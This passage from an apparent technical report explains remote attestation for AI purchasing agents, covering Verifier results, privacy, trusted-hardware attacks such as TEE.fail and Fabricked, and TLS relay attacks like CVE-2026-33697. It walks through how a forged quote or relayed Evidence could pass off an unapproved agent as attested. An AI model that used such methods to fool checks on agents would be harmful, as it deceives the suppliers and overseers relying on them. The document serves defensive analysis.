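The expiry time limits how long others should rely on the Verifier's conclusion, but it does not guarantee that the agent will stay the same until then. The nonce and the signature show that the Evidence was produced between 10:00:00 and 10:00:02, and the result does not cover the 238 seconds that follow. If the Verifier used an outdated list of revoked certificates, the result is also less current than its date suggests.

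With a shorter lifetime of 60 seconds, the result would have expired at 10:01:02, and the order would have required a new appraisal. That appraisal would have shown the new tool if the Evidence covered tools. But the buyer's agent would need up to 60 appraisals an hour instead of 12, and a change could still go unnoticed for almost a minute.

Voit and colleagues also list events that should trigger new Evidence, including a software update. A runtime could request a new appraisal whenever its tools change. But the supplier would still have the old result, and neither draft describes a way for the Verifier to withdraw it.

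Fossati and colleagues make the expiry time optional. If it is missing, the supplier needs its own limit on the result's age, or it could accept a result from last year.

### Passport or background check

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the result to reach a supplier. In the passport model, the buyer's agent obtains the result from the Verifier and shows it to suppliers, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the buyer's agent gives its Evidence to the supplier, which forwards it to the Verifier and receives the result, as an employer might contact a job applicant's university.

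| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The supplier checks a result that already exists | The supplier waits for the Verifier |
| Privacy | The supplier sees only the result | The supplier handles the Evidence and can read it unless it is encrypted |
| Availability | A short outage of the Verifier does no harm while the result is valid | An outage blocks new requests |
| Freshness | The result may be almost as old as its lifetime | The Evidence can date from the moment of the order |

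The passport model also reduces the Verifier's workload if one agent deals with hundreds of suppliers, but it requires a result format that all of them can read. In the background-check model, a supplier can forward Evidence in a format it cannot read.

Freshness is harder to judge in the passport model. The supplier can send its own nonce, but a correct reply shows only that the buyer's agent has just presented the result. The supplier must also learn from the agent how old the Evidence is. Suppose the agent produced the Evidence at 10:00:01. The supplier sends a nonce at 10:03:58, and the agent replies at 10:03:59 that the Evidence is 238 seconds old. At 10:04:00 the supplier adds the two seconds since it sent the nonce and gets 240 seconds, one more than the true age. This calculation is reliable only if the supplier has reason to believe the agent's figure, for example because attested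 software produced it.

For a parts order of this size, the background-check model is the better fit. A check begun when the order arrived at 10:04:00 would probably have finished by about 10:04:02 and would have covered the agent with its new tool. Two seconds hardly matter for goods that take days to deliver, and the supplier can hold the order if the Verifier is unavailable. The passport model is better for price enquiries and small repeat orders, where delays add up and mistakes do little harm.

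Voit and colleagues propose combining the two. The buyer's agent keeps a recent result from the Verifier. When the supplier sends a nonce, the protected part of the buyer's machine signs it together with a hash of the result and any new Evidence. The supplier checks both signatures and the time between them. In the parts order, the new Evidence could be a current hash of the tool list, which would have exposed the change without a second full appraisal. But the supplier would have to do a little of the Verifier's work by appraising that hash itself.

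### What Evidence reveals about the buyer

*Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026), an individual draft, argues that the RATS architecture pays too little attention to dishonest Verifiers and Relying Parties, and describes what they could learn by demanding Evidence. A list of software versions shows an attacker which known vulnerabilities to try, and an increase in the restart count can confirm that an attack worked. Even without a serial number, a combination of ordinary details may identify one machine and let several companies track it.

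A hash gives limited protection. Hashes of customised software quickly become unique, so they work as fingerprints. The supplier can hash a prompt it suspects the buyer is using and check whether the hashes match. It can also see when the prompt changes. A list of tools might reveal that the buyer uses a rival supplier's ordering service.

Ounsworth and Tschofenig propose that the buyer's agent keep a list of trusted Verifiers and encrypt sensitive Evidence so that only those Verifiers can read it. The supplier can then forward the Evidence without learning what it contains, which removes the main privacy objection to the background-check model. The Verifier must still see enough of the Evidence to appraise it.

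The result needs similar care, since a detailed result can reveal everything the encryption concealed. A supplier that only wants to know whether the agent meets a standard could receive "baseline satisfied" and a date. More complex cryptography can prove that a firmware version is recent enough without disclosing the version. Ounsworth and Tschofenig also want results restricted to one recipient unless the policy explicitly allows wider use. This makes tracking harder, but it removes much of the passport model's advantage, because the buyer's agent would need a separate result for each supplier.

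Protecting privacy also makes later investigation harder. EAR lets the Verifier include the complete original Evidence in its result, which would help an auditor three weeks later but would show the supplier every detail now. As a reasonable compromise, the Verifier could keep the Evidence and disclose it only in a dispute, although the buyer would then have to trust the Verifier to store it safely.

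### Who should run the Verifier

A dishonest Verifier can sign an affirming result for an agent it has never examined. The supplier should therefore care who runs the Verifier and what that company stands to gain.

If the cloud host that runs the buyer's agent also runs the Verifier, it can sign favourable results about its own machines, which defeats the purpose of the protected hardware. The advantage of this arrangement is that the host knows its own firmware well and could appraise it quickly.

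The chip maker is a better candidate to appraise the hardware claims. The supplier already has to trust it, because a chip maker that endorsed a false key could create convincing Evidence for a machine that did not exist. Relying on it for the appraisal as well adds little risk. However, the chip maker is unlikely to know which version of the agent software is current, let alone which prompt the buyer has approved.

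If the supplier ran the Verifier itself, no outsider could deceive it with a false result. But it would need Reference Values for every customer's hardware and software, and it would see all of their Evidence. Its results would also do little to support its case in the dispute over 400 or 4,000 parts, since it could have written them afterwards.

An independent company is more convincing to both sides. It might still favour the customer who pays it, or an attacker might steal its signing key. It also accumulates Evidence from many companies. For the parts order, costing more than the alternatives would not be a good reason to reject it, given the sums at stake.

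Only the chip maker could fake the hardware's signature on the Evidence without breaking the hardware. If somebody keeps the Evidence, the Reference Values and the policy in force at the time, an auditor can repeat the appraisal and expose a false result. The supplier can also divide the appraisal, with the chip maker appraising the processor and an independent company appraising the agent. Voit and colleagues suggest such a division when they ask whether one Verifier can cover all the claims that a Relying Party needs.

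A Verifier can also undergo attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe a Relying Party that treats the Verifier as an Attester and appraises its Evidence before accepting its results about others. The supplier has to perform this first appraisal itself or trust another Verifier. But the supplier needs Reference Values for only one program, the Verifier's, and if the code is open source, it may be able to build the program and compute the expected hash.

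This would show that the Verifier runs the right software, but not that the software holds the right Reference Values. A genuine copy of Veraison would approve a malicious agent if somebody had added that agent's hash to its list of approved values. The Verifier's Evidence should therefore also cover its policy and Reference Values. The version number in an EAR message can't replace this Evidence, because it is only the Verifier's statement about itself.

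### How appraisals go wrong

An incomplete appraisal can look like a good one, as in an example by Fossati and colleagues. A Verifier appraises an Arm machine and the confidential workload running on it. The Verifier has no Reference Values for the workload's programs, so it makes no claim about them. It recognises the workload's identity, and because that is its only finding, the overall tier is affirming. The draft leaves the Relying Party to complete the appraisal.

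The buyer's agent could receive an affirming result in the same way even if nobody has checked its code. The supplier can protect itself by requiring an affirming value for each claim it cares about and treating a missing claim as a failure. Reading only the overall tier doesn't provide this protection. Fossati and colleagues allow a requester to have the individual claims left out, though they recommend against it.

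Lapsed Endorsements usually cause the opposite error. If a certificate for the chip's key has expired, a healthy machine fails its appraisal. The Verifier would probably report the value 99, meaning that cryptographic validation of the Evidence failed, and the supplier could not tell from this whether the cause was an expired certificate or a forgery. An administrator under pressure to restore service may be tempted to switch off the date check. Doing so might be tolerable for a few hours, but also switching off the check for revoked certificates would let in machines whose keys the maker knows to be compromised.

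A policy can also be too broad from the start. If the Verifier accepts any machine with a genuine processor from one maker and the approved firmware, anyone can rent such a machine and run any agent on it.

Birkholz and colleagues suggest two ways to narrow the policy. The Verifier can store the keys of individual machines, or the owner can run an Endorser that vouches only for the owner's machines. The second option is easier to manage for a large number of machines. They consider such limits important because someone who physically holds a device can attack it in more ways, and a policy that accepts every chip from one maker also accepts chips in an attacker's possession.

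## How far to trust the hardware behind the signature

An attacker who holds a chip may be able to steal its signing key. A dishonest buyer could then obtain an affirming Attestation Result for an agent that has never run on protected hardware.

### What a quote rests on

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes how AMD's SEV-SNP produces a quote, which AMD calls an attestation report. When the host creates a confidential virtual machine, a security processor on the chip hashes the machine's initial memory. If software in the machine later requests a report, the security processor signs the hash with a key that is unique to the chip and certified by AMD. The report also lists options fixed at launch, such as whether debug mode is on, which would let the host read and change the machine's memory.

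The supplier therefore relies on a secret key, AMD's certificate for that key, and the isolation of the virtual machine. If only the isolation fails, the quote may be genuine, but the host can read the agent's secrets or alter its code after the measurement. It is worse if the host can influence the security processor, which may then sign a false hash with the real key. If the key leaks, an attacker can sign any claims on an ordinary laptop, without the chip. A false certificate from AMD would have the same effect.

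In the parts order, a forger with a stolen key would receive the nonce at 10:00:00, copy it into a quote, fill in the hashes of an approved agent and sign. The Verifier would find a valid signature, the right nonce and matching hashes, and at 10:00:02 it would issue an affirming result about an agent that did not exist. The appraisal would not catch this because a verifier cannot know whether a compromised key signed the quote (Keysight, 2025).

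### Attacks by someone at the machine

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers demonstrated each of these failures except the false certificate on commercial server processors. BadRAM, published in December 2024, affected mainly AMD. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, it allowed an attacker to manipulate attestation on AMD machines and so hide changes to a supposedly secure virtual machine. On Intel's SGX and TDX it revealed only patterns of memory access. (SGX is an older Intel technology that protects only part of a program.)

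The attacker does not always need physical access to the server. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists two alternatives: control of the operating system on a machine with non-compliant memory modules, or control over updates to the server's start-up firmware. AMD released new firmware, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed the fix.

The attacks of autumn 2025 did more damage to attestation. WireTap extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX machine "in fully trusted status", according to its discoverers (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker needs physical access to the server, but could get it in the supply chain before the buyer receives the machine. An attacker can build the equipment from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek.

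TEE.fail extended this to newer processors. Its discoverers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), write that they extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With such keys they could also defeat Nvidia's GPU protection and run AI workloads without a TEE. One attack could therefore compromise both parts of the Evidence from a system like Omega, which combines an AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel, a requirement that would hardly stop someone who owns the server.

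Battering RAM, from the same period, needs the cheapest equipment of the three. KU Leuven, which led the work, reports that the team extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers.

Neither chip maker changed its position in response. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD announces no fix for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) or for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). None of the three notices assigns a severity score.

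### Attacks by whoever runs the host

The attacks Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus, which a group at ETH Zurich published in 2026, need no equipment or physical access. They do require administrative control of the host, including its hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. SEV-SNP's threat model treats the hypervisor and start-up firmware as untrusted because the cloud provider controls both, according to the group's website, XCA. AMD therefore issued fixes for all three.

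Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that Fabricked gives a malicious host full access to a protected machine's memory and lets it forge attestation reports. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) describes an attack that can also forge attestation, and can switch on debug mode in a machine that is supposed to forbid it. Giersfeld and colleagues measured attack times of 1 to 25 milliseconds and say the attack is hard to detect.

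AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious Staleus is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that a practical attack depends on precise timing and mentions only a possible loss of integrity. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) claims a 100% success rate and the ability to both read and change protected memory. The researchers tested one processor from each of two generations, so the success rate may not hold for every model. Still, it is an experimental result, and a supplier would be wise to assume it when planning.

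In the table, severity scores are on the CVSS scale, an industry standard that runs from 0 to 10.

| Attack | Products | Access and equipment | What it exposed | Score | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD EPYC, 3rd and 4th generation | Usually physical; about 10 dollars, according to SecurityWeek | Guest memory open to alteration, false attestation | 5.3 | Firmware fix |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on 3rd generation Xeon | Physical; under 1,000 dollars, according to SecurityWeek | Attestation key | None | Out of scope |
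| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on 3rd generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Physical; under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven | Protected data | None | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| TEE.fail | Intel 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP; Nvidia GPUs indirectly | Physical, plus control of the kernel; under 1,000 dollars, according to The Hacker News | Attestation keys and protected data | None | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
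| Fabricked | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Control of the host; no equipment | Protected data, forged attestation | 5.9 | Firmware fix |
| BreakFAST | AMD EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005; one of its two flaws also affects 7003 | Control of the host; no equipment | Protected data, forged attestation | 8.5 and 5.9 | Firmware fix |
| Staleus | AMD EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Control of the host; no equipment | Protected data, and the stored data behind the attestation report | 4.0 | Firmware fix |

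The severity scores are a poor guide for the supplier. A flaw scores lower if the attacker first needs high privileges on the machine. That makes sense for a company worried about outside hackers, but the buyer already has those privileges on its own server. The most damaging attacks on signing keys have no score because the makers do not count them as vulnerabilities.

The list of attacks is also growing. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another software-only attack that can forge valid reports. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD dated part of its fix August 12 and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. The same page describes DDRop, a physical attack from September 2026 that works against Intel and AMD with equipment costing under 200 dollars. A policy that names the attacks it covers would need amending every few months.

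### Should physical attacks count?

The chip makers have a reasonable case. They designed these products mainly for customers who rent machines in cloud data centres, where few people can reach a server and the provider would lose a lot of business if its staff tampered with one. AMD publishes its threat model, so customers can check what the product does not cover. Complete protection would also be difficult. According to The Hacker News, the current designs can encrypt a cloud server's large memory only by giving up freshness, the guarantee that the processor reads the latest version of its data.

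AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but the company still released fixes as an extra layer of defence. A physical attack may therefore get a fix if firmware can provide one, though fixes for WireTap and TEE.fail may have to wait for new hardware.

The argument against the makers starts from the purpose of the technology, which is to protect data from the machine's operator, who is also the party best placed to open the machine. Keysight argues that one physical attack outside the threat model can undermine every system that relies on SGX attestation, because a key stolen from one machine can sign false quotes for use anywhere.

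This objection is stronger for AI agents than for the cloud. A cloud customer uses attestation to check the host, while the supplier in the parts order uses it to check the buyer, who may be both the customer and the host. A buyer with its own server has no guards to get past, can take as long as it likes, and may gain from lying about what the machine runs. Birkholz and colleagues' warning about attackers who physically hold a device applies directly to this buyer.

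The makers' exclusion fairly describes what they sell, but it means that a quote from a server in the buyer's own building is weak evidence that the buyer is honest. The quote can still reveal an outdated model or a break-in by an outsider who controls only the agent.

### Firmware versions and stolen keys

When a maker fixes a flaw, a Verifier can check whether a machine has the fix. The attestation report includes version numbers for the trusted computing base (TCB), the components that everything else depends on for security. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum version numbers for protection against Fabricked, which in decimal are 29 for the EPYC 7003 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 for the 9005 series. A Verifier needs a separate threshold for each series, because a 9004 machine at version 20 would pass the test for a 9005 but still be vulnerable.

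AMD gave this firmware to server makers about four months before publishing the flaw in April 2026. Each server maker then had to prepare its own update, and each operator had to install it. The supplier cannot make the buyer install the update, but it can refuse results for machines below the minimum.

The Verifier has less guidance on the other two software attacks, Staleus and BreakFAST. AMD's notice on Staleus lists no minimum version, and AMD (2026) removed the minimum versions from its BreakFAST notice on 24 September. The firmware packages that fix these attacks carry the same version numbers as those for Fabricked, so a machine that meets the Fabricked thresholds probably has all three fixes. But AMD does not promise this, and its removal of the BreakFAST values is a reason for caution. For a large order, the Verifier should ask for separate evidence of the installed platform firmware.

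BadRAM is easier to check for. One bit in the attestation report shows that the machine has tested its memory since the last restart and found no sign of the problem. AMD's August 2026 notice refers to the same bit for its extra fixes.

None of these checks can detect a stolen key, because the forger chooses the version numbers and sets the bits. The maker can respond by revoking the compromised key's certificate. Since each SGX machine has its own key, as Keysight notes, the maker can revoke one without affecting the others. But somebody has to discover the theft first, which is hard if the thief forges only one quote a month. A Verifier might notice one chip's key in use for two machines in different countries, or more quotes than a single machine could plausibly produce.

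If a key is revoked on Monday, a Verifier that downloads the list of revoked certificates every Sunday would accept that key for another six days.

Makers can also restore trust in a whole product line after a flaw. *SGX.fail*, an older study of Intel's technology, reports that SGX has procedures for this, which use microcode updates (changes to the processor's internal instructions) and renewed attestation. Recovery depends on a corrected version that the Verifier can require, so it isn't possible when the maker plans no fix.

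### What the supplier should ask about a 40,000-euro order

If the buyer's agent runs on an EPYC 9004 server, the supplier can require the Verifier to reject any attestation report that shows a TCB version below 28, lacks the BadRAM bit or relies on a revoked certificate. These checks take little enough computation to run on every order.

The server's location matters more. If the buyer rents the machine from a large cloud provider, the buyer controls neither the hypervisor nor the building, and the provider has little reason to risk its reputation over somebody else's parts. If the server is in the buyer's office, the buyer can attempt TEE.fail, which AMD does not plan to fix, and any other attack on this processor that the installed firmware does not prevent.

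A quote does not normally show which of these is the case. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* attributes a related protocol flaw, CVE-2026-33697, to checking the software's integrity but not the server's location. The supplier could accept only chips that the cloud provider has listed as its own. A key stolen from a chip in the buyer's office would then be useless, but one stolen from the provider's own servers would still work.

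The supplier could also require machines from two different vendors to sign each order. The agent might run on an AMD machine, for instance, while a small program on an Intel machine checks each order against the buyer's spending limit before signing it. An attacker would then have to defeat both designs to forge an order. This would help against Staleus, which the researchers say does not apply to Intel's TDX. It would help much less if the buyer owned both machines, since DDRop and TEE.fail work against both vendors' hardware, so the second machine should belong to somebody else.

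How much of this is worthwhile depends on how much a forged quote could cost the supplier. Having to buy 1,000 dollars of equipment does little to deter forgery when a single order is worth 40,000 euros and a stolen key can be reused for many orders. The risk of prosecution and the skill required probably deter more buyers than the price does.

A forged quote could also help the buyer in the later dispute. For example, the quote might state that a policy capped orders at 500 parts, when the real agent had no cap and ordered 4,000. If the buyer later regretted the purchase, it could cite the attested cap as proof that its agent had ordered only 400. A supplier that shipped the goods without checking the order against the cap would then hold Evidence that favoured the buyer.

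Suppose a call to the buyer's purchasing manager, on a number the supplier already has on file, costs 20 euros in staff time. If the call always exposes a false order, and the supplier would otherwise lose the full value, it pays for itself when the probability of a forgery exceeds

20 / 40,000 = 0.05%, or one order in 2,000.

For an order of 4,000 euros, the threshold is 0.5%, or one in 200. The supplier might recover some of the goods, which would raise both thresholds, and nobody has good figures for how often companies forge quotes. Still, the chance of forgery could easily exceed one in 2,000 when the buyer controls the server. The supplier should make the call before it ships 4,000 parts, or ask for payment in advance. For 400 parts to a regular customer on a listed cloud machine, the automatic checks are probably enough.

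## Tying the Evidence to the connection

An impostor may not need to break any hardware, because it can often get Evidence from a genuine agent by asking for it. Suppose a third company trades with both the buyer and the supplier. It runs an unapproved agent but claims to run the same software as the buyer. At 10:00:00 the supplier sends it a nonce and asks for Evidence. The third company has an order open with the buyer's agent, and passes the nonce to that agent as if the request were its own. The buyer's agent signs truthful Evidence containing the nonce, and the third company forwards it to the supplier.

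At 10:00:02 the Verifier issues an affirming result. It is correct about the buyer's agent, but the supplier is connected to a different one.

### Relay and diversion

This is a relay attack involving a Relying Party (the supplier), an impostor (the third company) and a genuine agent (the buyer's). One company can control both the impostor and the genuine agent. For example, the buyer could keep an approved agent on one server to answer requests for Evidence, while an unapproved agent on another server places the orders. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of this arrangement, in which the attested properties belong to a third system under the attacker's control.

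A diversion attack sends the connection to a machine that the Relying Party did not mean to reach. For example, an attacker who has broken into one server of an approved type could redirect a healthy server's traffic to it. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, warn that attestation alone can allow identity spoofing, especially when a whole class of hardware has an undisclosed flaw. They recommend combining attestation with ordinary certificates.

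The usual defence against relaying is channel binding, a cryptographic tie between Evidence and one connection. The Evidence contains a value that depends on the connection, and the Relying Party rejects the Evidence if its own connection gives a different value. Researchers disagree about which value to use.

### The TLS handshake

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects most web traffic, and agents commonly use it too. Before any data flows, the two sides carry out a handshake:

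1. The client sends a ClientHello with a random number and a key share.
2. The server answers with a ServerHello, which has its own random number and key share.
3. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the messages so far, and a Finished message that confirms them.
4. The client checks these and sends its own Finished message. It can also send a certificate if the server asks for one.

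The key shares let both sides compute a common secret that an eavesdropper cannot. In a toy version, each side picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power and sends the remainder after division by 23. The buyer's agent picks 3 and sends 10. The supplier picks 7 and sends 17. The agent computes 17³, the supplier computes 10⁷, and both get a remainder of 14 after dividing by 23.

An impostor between them has to run a separate exchange with each side. If it picks 2, it sends 2 to both, and ends up sharing the number 13 with the supplier and 8 with the buyer's agent. Real key exchanges use numbers far too large to guess, so the two connections practically never produce the same secret.

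TLS 1.3 derives several keys from the shared secret and the messages exchanged. Handshake traffic keys protect the later part of the handshake, and application traffic keys protect the data that follows. After the handshake, both sides can also derive an exported value, a secret number that other protocols can use.

### Before, during or after the handshake

Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, classifies protocols by when the Attester signs its claims.

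| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that the Evidence describes | An earlier state | The state when the connection opens | The state at each request |
| Change to TLS | None | A new extension | None to the handshake |
| Where the delay falls | Before the connection | In the handshake | Between the handshake and the first data |
| New Evidence later | New Evidence and a new connection | Usually a new connection | A request on the same connection |
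| Examples | Intel's RA-TLS | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Google, Microsoft, SCONE |

Yaroslav Rosomakho, who co-chairs the IETF's working group on the subject but was writing as an individual, points out that Evidence signed before the connection needs no changes to TLS and is easy to store and reuse. A short validity period may be enough for some uses, but the agent may have changed by the time it connects.

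Attesting during the handshake is favoured partly for speed, because it needs no further exchange of messages. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems doubts that this matters. In his test, setting up a network connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. Opening a TLS connection and receiving Evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds with AMD's SEV-SNP and 1,020 with Intel's TDX. Checking the TDX Evidence added 340 milliseconds, for a total of about 1.4 seconds. These are preliminary figures from one laboratory, and Rosomakho objects that an extra exchange takes longer between continents. Rudy's view still deserves weight because his company's product attests during the handshake.

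Sardar also argues that an agent's model weights and context are not available as claims during the handshake. This seems overstated for the weights, because an agent may have loaded and hashed them hours earlier. The claim is true of anything that changes after the handshake, such as the tool the buyer enabled at 10:02:00.

### Why a nonce or a public key does not suffice

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) compares seven values that an Attester could include in its Evidence. It treats the TLS server as the Attester, whereas in the parts order the buyer's agent is the client. The last column follows from how TLS computes each value.

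| No. | Binding material | Used by | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI system | Anything from the server |
| 2 | Client's attestation nonce | | Anything from the server |
| 3 | Early exporter | | Anything from the server |
| 4 | Server's public key | | Anything specific to the connection |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | | Anything from the server |
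| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | The server's key share |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | | The server's key share |

The early exporter is a value that TLS can derive before the server replies. Sheffer and colleagues note that it contains no secret unless the two sides already share a key, and that it depends only on the ClientHello.

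A nonce does not show who delivered the Evidence, so the third company could relay it without a stolen key.

Including the genuine agent's public key in the Evidence prevents this simple version of the attack, because TLS requires the server to sign the handshake with the matching private key. An impostor who has only the Evidence cannot produce that signature. But an impostor who has stolen the private key can run its own handshake with the client, present the genuine agent's Evidence, and sign with the stolen key. Adding a nonce makes little difference, since the impostor can forward it to the genuine agent.

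The private key might leak in several ways. Sardar and colleagues mention a bug in the agent's code and systems where another program supplies the key while the agent is running. In the second case, the key exists outside the agent from the start.

None of the seven values includes the server's fresh key share. Evidence that contains one of them can therefore be valid on a connection whose encryption keys the genuine agent has never held.

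### Three levels of binding

Sardar and colleagues state the goal as a condition on every piece of Evidence. If the client accepts Evidence *ev* on a connection with secret *x*, and the server produced *ev* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* must equal *y*. The toy impostor violates this condition because the two secrets are 13 and 8.

The strength of the condition depends on which secret *x* and *y* stand for.

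| Level | Secret | Part of the handshake it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret from the key exchange | The two key shares |
| 2 | Client's handshake traffic key | The complete ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | Client's application traffic key | Everything from the ClientHello to the server's Finished message |

A protocol that achieves level 3 also achieves level 2, and one that achieves level 2 also achieves level 1.

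In their view, attestation during the handshake can reach level 2 at best, which is insufficient. At that stage the client has not yet authenticated the server, so the Evidence refers to an unknown peer. The client's handshake key encrypts only its Finished message, while its application key encrypts the confidential data that attestation is supposed to protect.

### CVE-2026-33697

The best-documented case is Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in protected hardware. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry dated 26 March 2026 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists all versions from 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable to a relay attack on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The developers redesigned the attested connection in version 0.7.0, but the flaw remained.

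The attacker must first extract the temporary private key the server uses in the attested handshake. According to NVD, this is possible through physical access to the server, a transient execution attack (which exploits work a processor does in advance and then discards) or another side channel. The attacker can then impersonate the attested service and receive data the client meant only for the genuine service.

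Sardar and colleagues rate the severity at 7.5 out of 10 (high). NIST had not added its own score to the NVD entry when it last modified the entry on 17 June. The attack requires a key that may be difficult to obtain, so the score does not mean that anyone on the internet could carry it out.

The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks or proves that none exist within the model. Its results depend on what the model allows the attacker to do. If the model assumes that the private key never leaks, ProVerif does not find the attack on a public-key binding.

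The researchers also say that Contrast, Meta's system, the consortium's prototype and three IETF drafts are vulnerable. The design they attribute to Meta uses only a nonce, which would make it easier to attack than Cocos AI. Their slides contain no replies from the companies. The researchers say several more vulnerabilities are going through confidential disclosure.

No patch or complete workaround existed when NVD published the entry. The entry recommends current firmware and strict appraisal policies, and suggests that both sides attest and use certificates from a recognised authority. These measures make the attack harder but do not change how the evidence is bound to the connection.

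### Is the binding or the hardware at fault?

NVD calls the weakness in Cocos AI architectural, and its account supports that. The Evidence was tied to a key but not to the connection, so an attacker with a single leaked key could pass off another machine as the attested one. Because the attack begins with a stolen key, the designers could reasonably say that the hardware or the code protecting the key failed first, but a stronger binding would limit the damage from such a leak. It would not help against a thief with the hardware's attestation key, who can sign Evidence containing any binding value.

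The more serious dispute is about attestation during the handshake in general. Sheffer and colleagues replied in the August 2026 revision of their draft, one of the three that the researchers call vulnerable. The draft derives its binding value, or binder, from a hash of the complete ClientHello and ServerHello together with the Attester's public key. Both sides contribute fresh random numbers and key shares, so neither can make the hash match another connection's.

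They argue that this protects against relaying just as well as an exported value does. The two messages don't need to be secret, because an eavesdropper who copies them still lacks the private numbers behind the key shares. An exported value would also be available too late, since TLS computes it only after the handshake.

This argument looks sound if the TLS software runs inside the attested environment. A genuine agent would then sign only for a handshake in which it had created one of the key shares, and an impostor with a stolen identity key would still lack the secret behind that share. If TLS runs outside, a dishonest host could give the environment a hash from the host's own handshake and ask for a signature. Sheffer and colleagues answer that a properly built environment checks that the binder contains the public key it holds, but this check may not stop a host that has also stolen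 the private key.

The argument is not a proof, and the draft says its security properties still need formal validation. The revision disputes the criticism, but the revision history lists no change to the binder in August.

Another approach puts the server's key share directly into the Evidence. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which computes

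b = H(server-role tag, key-exchange group, Y),

where Y is the server's key share. The client computes the same hash from the ServerHello it received and compares the two. Software inside the protected machine watches which local connection sent Y, so the TLS library needs no changes. But the Relying Party has to trust the operating system's core and the TLS library to keep the secret behind Y inside the machine.

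For the parts order, a protocol that attests the client comes closer to what the supplier needs. *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes one that uses a TPM and ties the identity of the client's machine to the code running on it. Its designers used the Tamarin prover to check it against attacks, including relay attacks, by someone who controls the network.

The people in this dispute have a stake in its outcome. Sardar co-wrote the vulnerability analysis and the leading proposal for attestation after the handshake, and wrote the comparison that favours this approach. But Sheffer, Mihalcea, Fossati and Reddy are named on both that proposal and the draft for attestation during the handshake. Arm, which employs two of that draft's five authors, designs attestation hardware and would benefit from either approach. Companies with a working product have a reason to prefer a standard that resembles it.

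### The proposal for attestation after the handshake

In Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, attestation uses messages that TLS already defines for proving an identity on an open connection. The draft also goes by its file name, draft-fossati-seat-expat. Applied to the parts order with a background check, it works as follows:

1. **Handshake.** The buyer's agent opens an ordinary TLS connection. Only the supplier proves its identity at this stage.
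2. **Request.** The supplier sends an authenticator request with the Verifier's nonce. An empty field called cmw_attestation signals that it wants attestation.
3. **Binder.** The buyer's agent derives a 32-byte exported value from the connection and the nonce. It then computes binder = Hash(public key ‖ exported value).
4. **Evidence.** The protected hardware signs Evidence that contains the binder, the measurements and a hash of the agent's public key.
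5. **Reply.** The agent sends a certificate message with the Evidence in it, a signature made with its private key, and a Finished message that confirms the exchange.
6. **Check.** The supplier checks the certificate, the signature and the Finished message. It computes the binder from its own side of the connection and compares it with the one in the Evidence, or asks the Verifier to compare them.
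7. **Appraisal.** The supplier forwards the Evidence to the Verifier and waits for the Attestation Result. Only then may either side send application data.

The exported value comes from the completed handshake, so the design is meant to reach level 3, but Sardar and colleagues describe the formal analysis of attestation after the handshake as unfinished. The July revision is also inconsistent about the label for deriving the exported value, which is "Attestation" in one passage and "Attestation Binding" in another. Programs that followed different passages would compute different binders and reject each other's genuine Evidence.

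The binder can guarantee security only if the agent's private key is generated in the protected environment and never leaves it. Sardar and colleagues also require the measurements to include the TLS software and want only signed code to be able to trigger Evidence production. Otherwise, the buyer could run the connection on one machine and use another to sign the binder.

The first attestation adds at least one exchange of messages, plus the time to produce and appraise the Evidence. If Rudy's figures are typical, the total is roughly one second or less on neighbouring AMD machines and somewhat more on Intel ones, which is unimportant for a parts order. Later attestations on the same connection each take one round trip, while reconnecting takes one and a half by Sardar's count. Rosomakho warns that a pause mid-session could disrupt streaming and other real-time uses more than a slow start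 would.

TLS normally lets a returning client resume an earlier session or send data in its first message. The draft forbids both, because software might otherwise use a resumed session before attestation has finished. Every new connection therefore needs a new key exchange, which adds work for agents that connect often.

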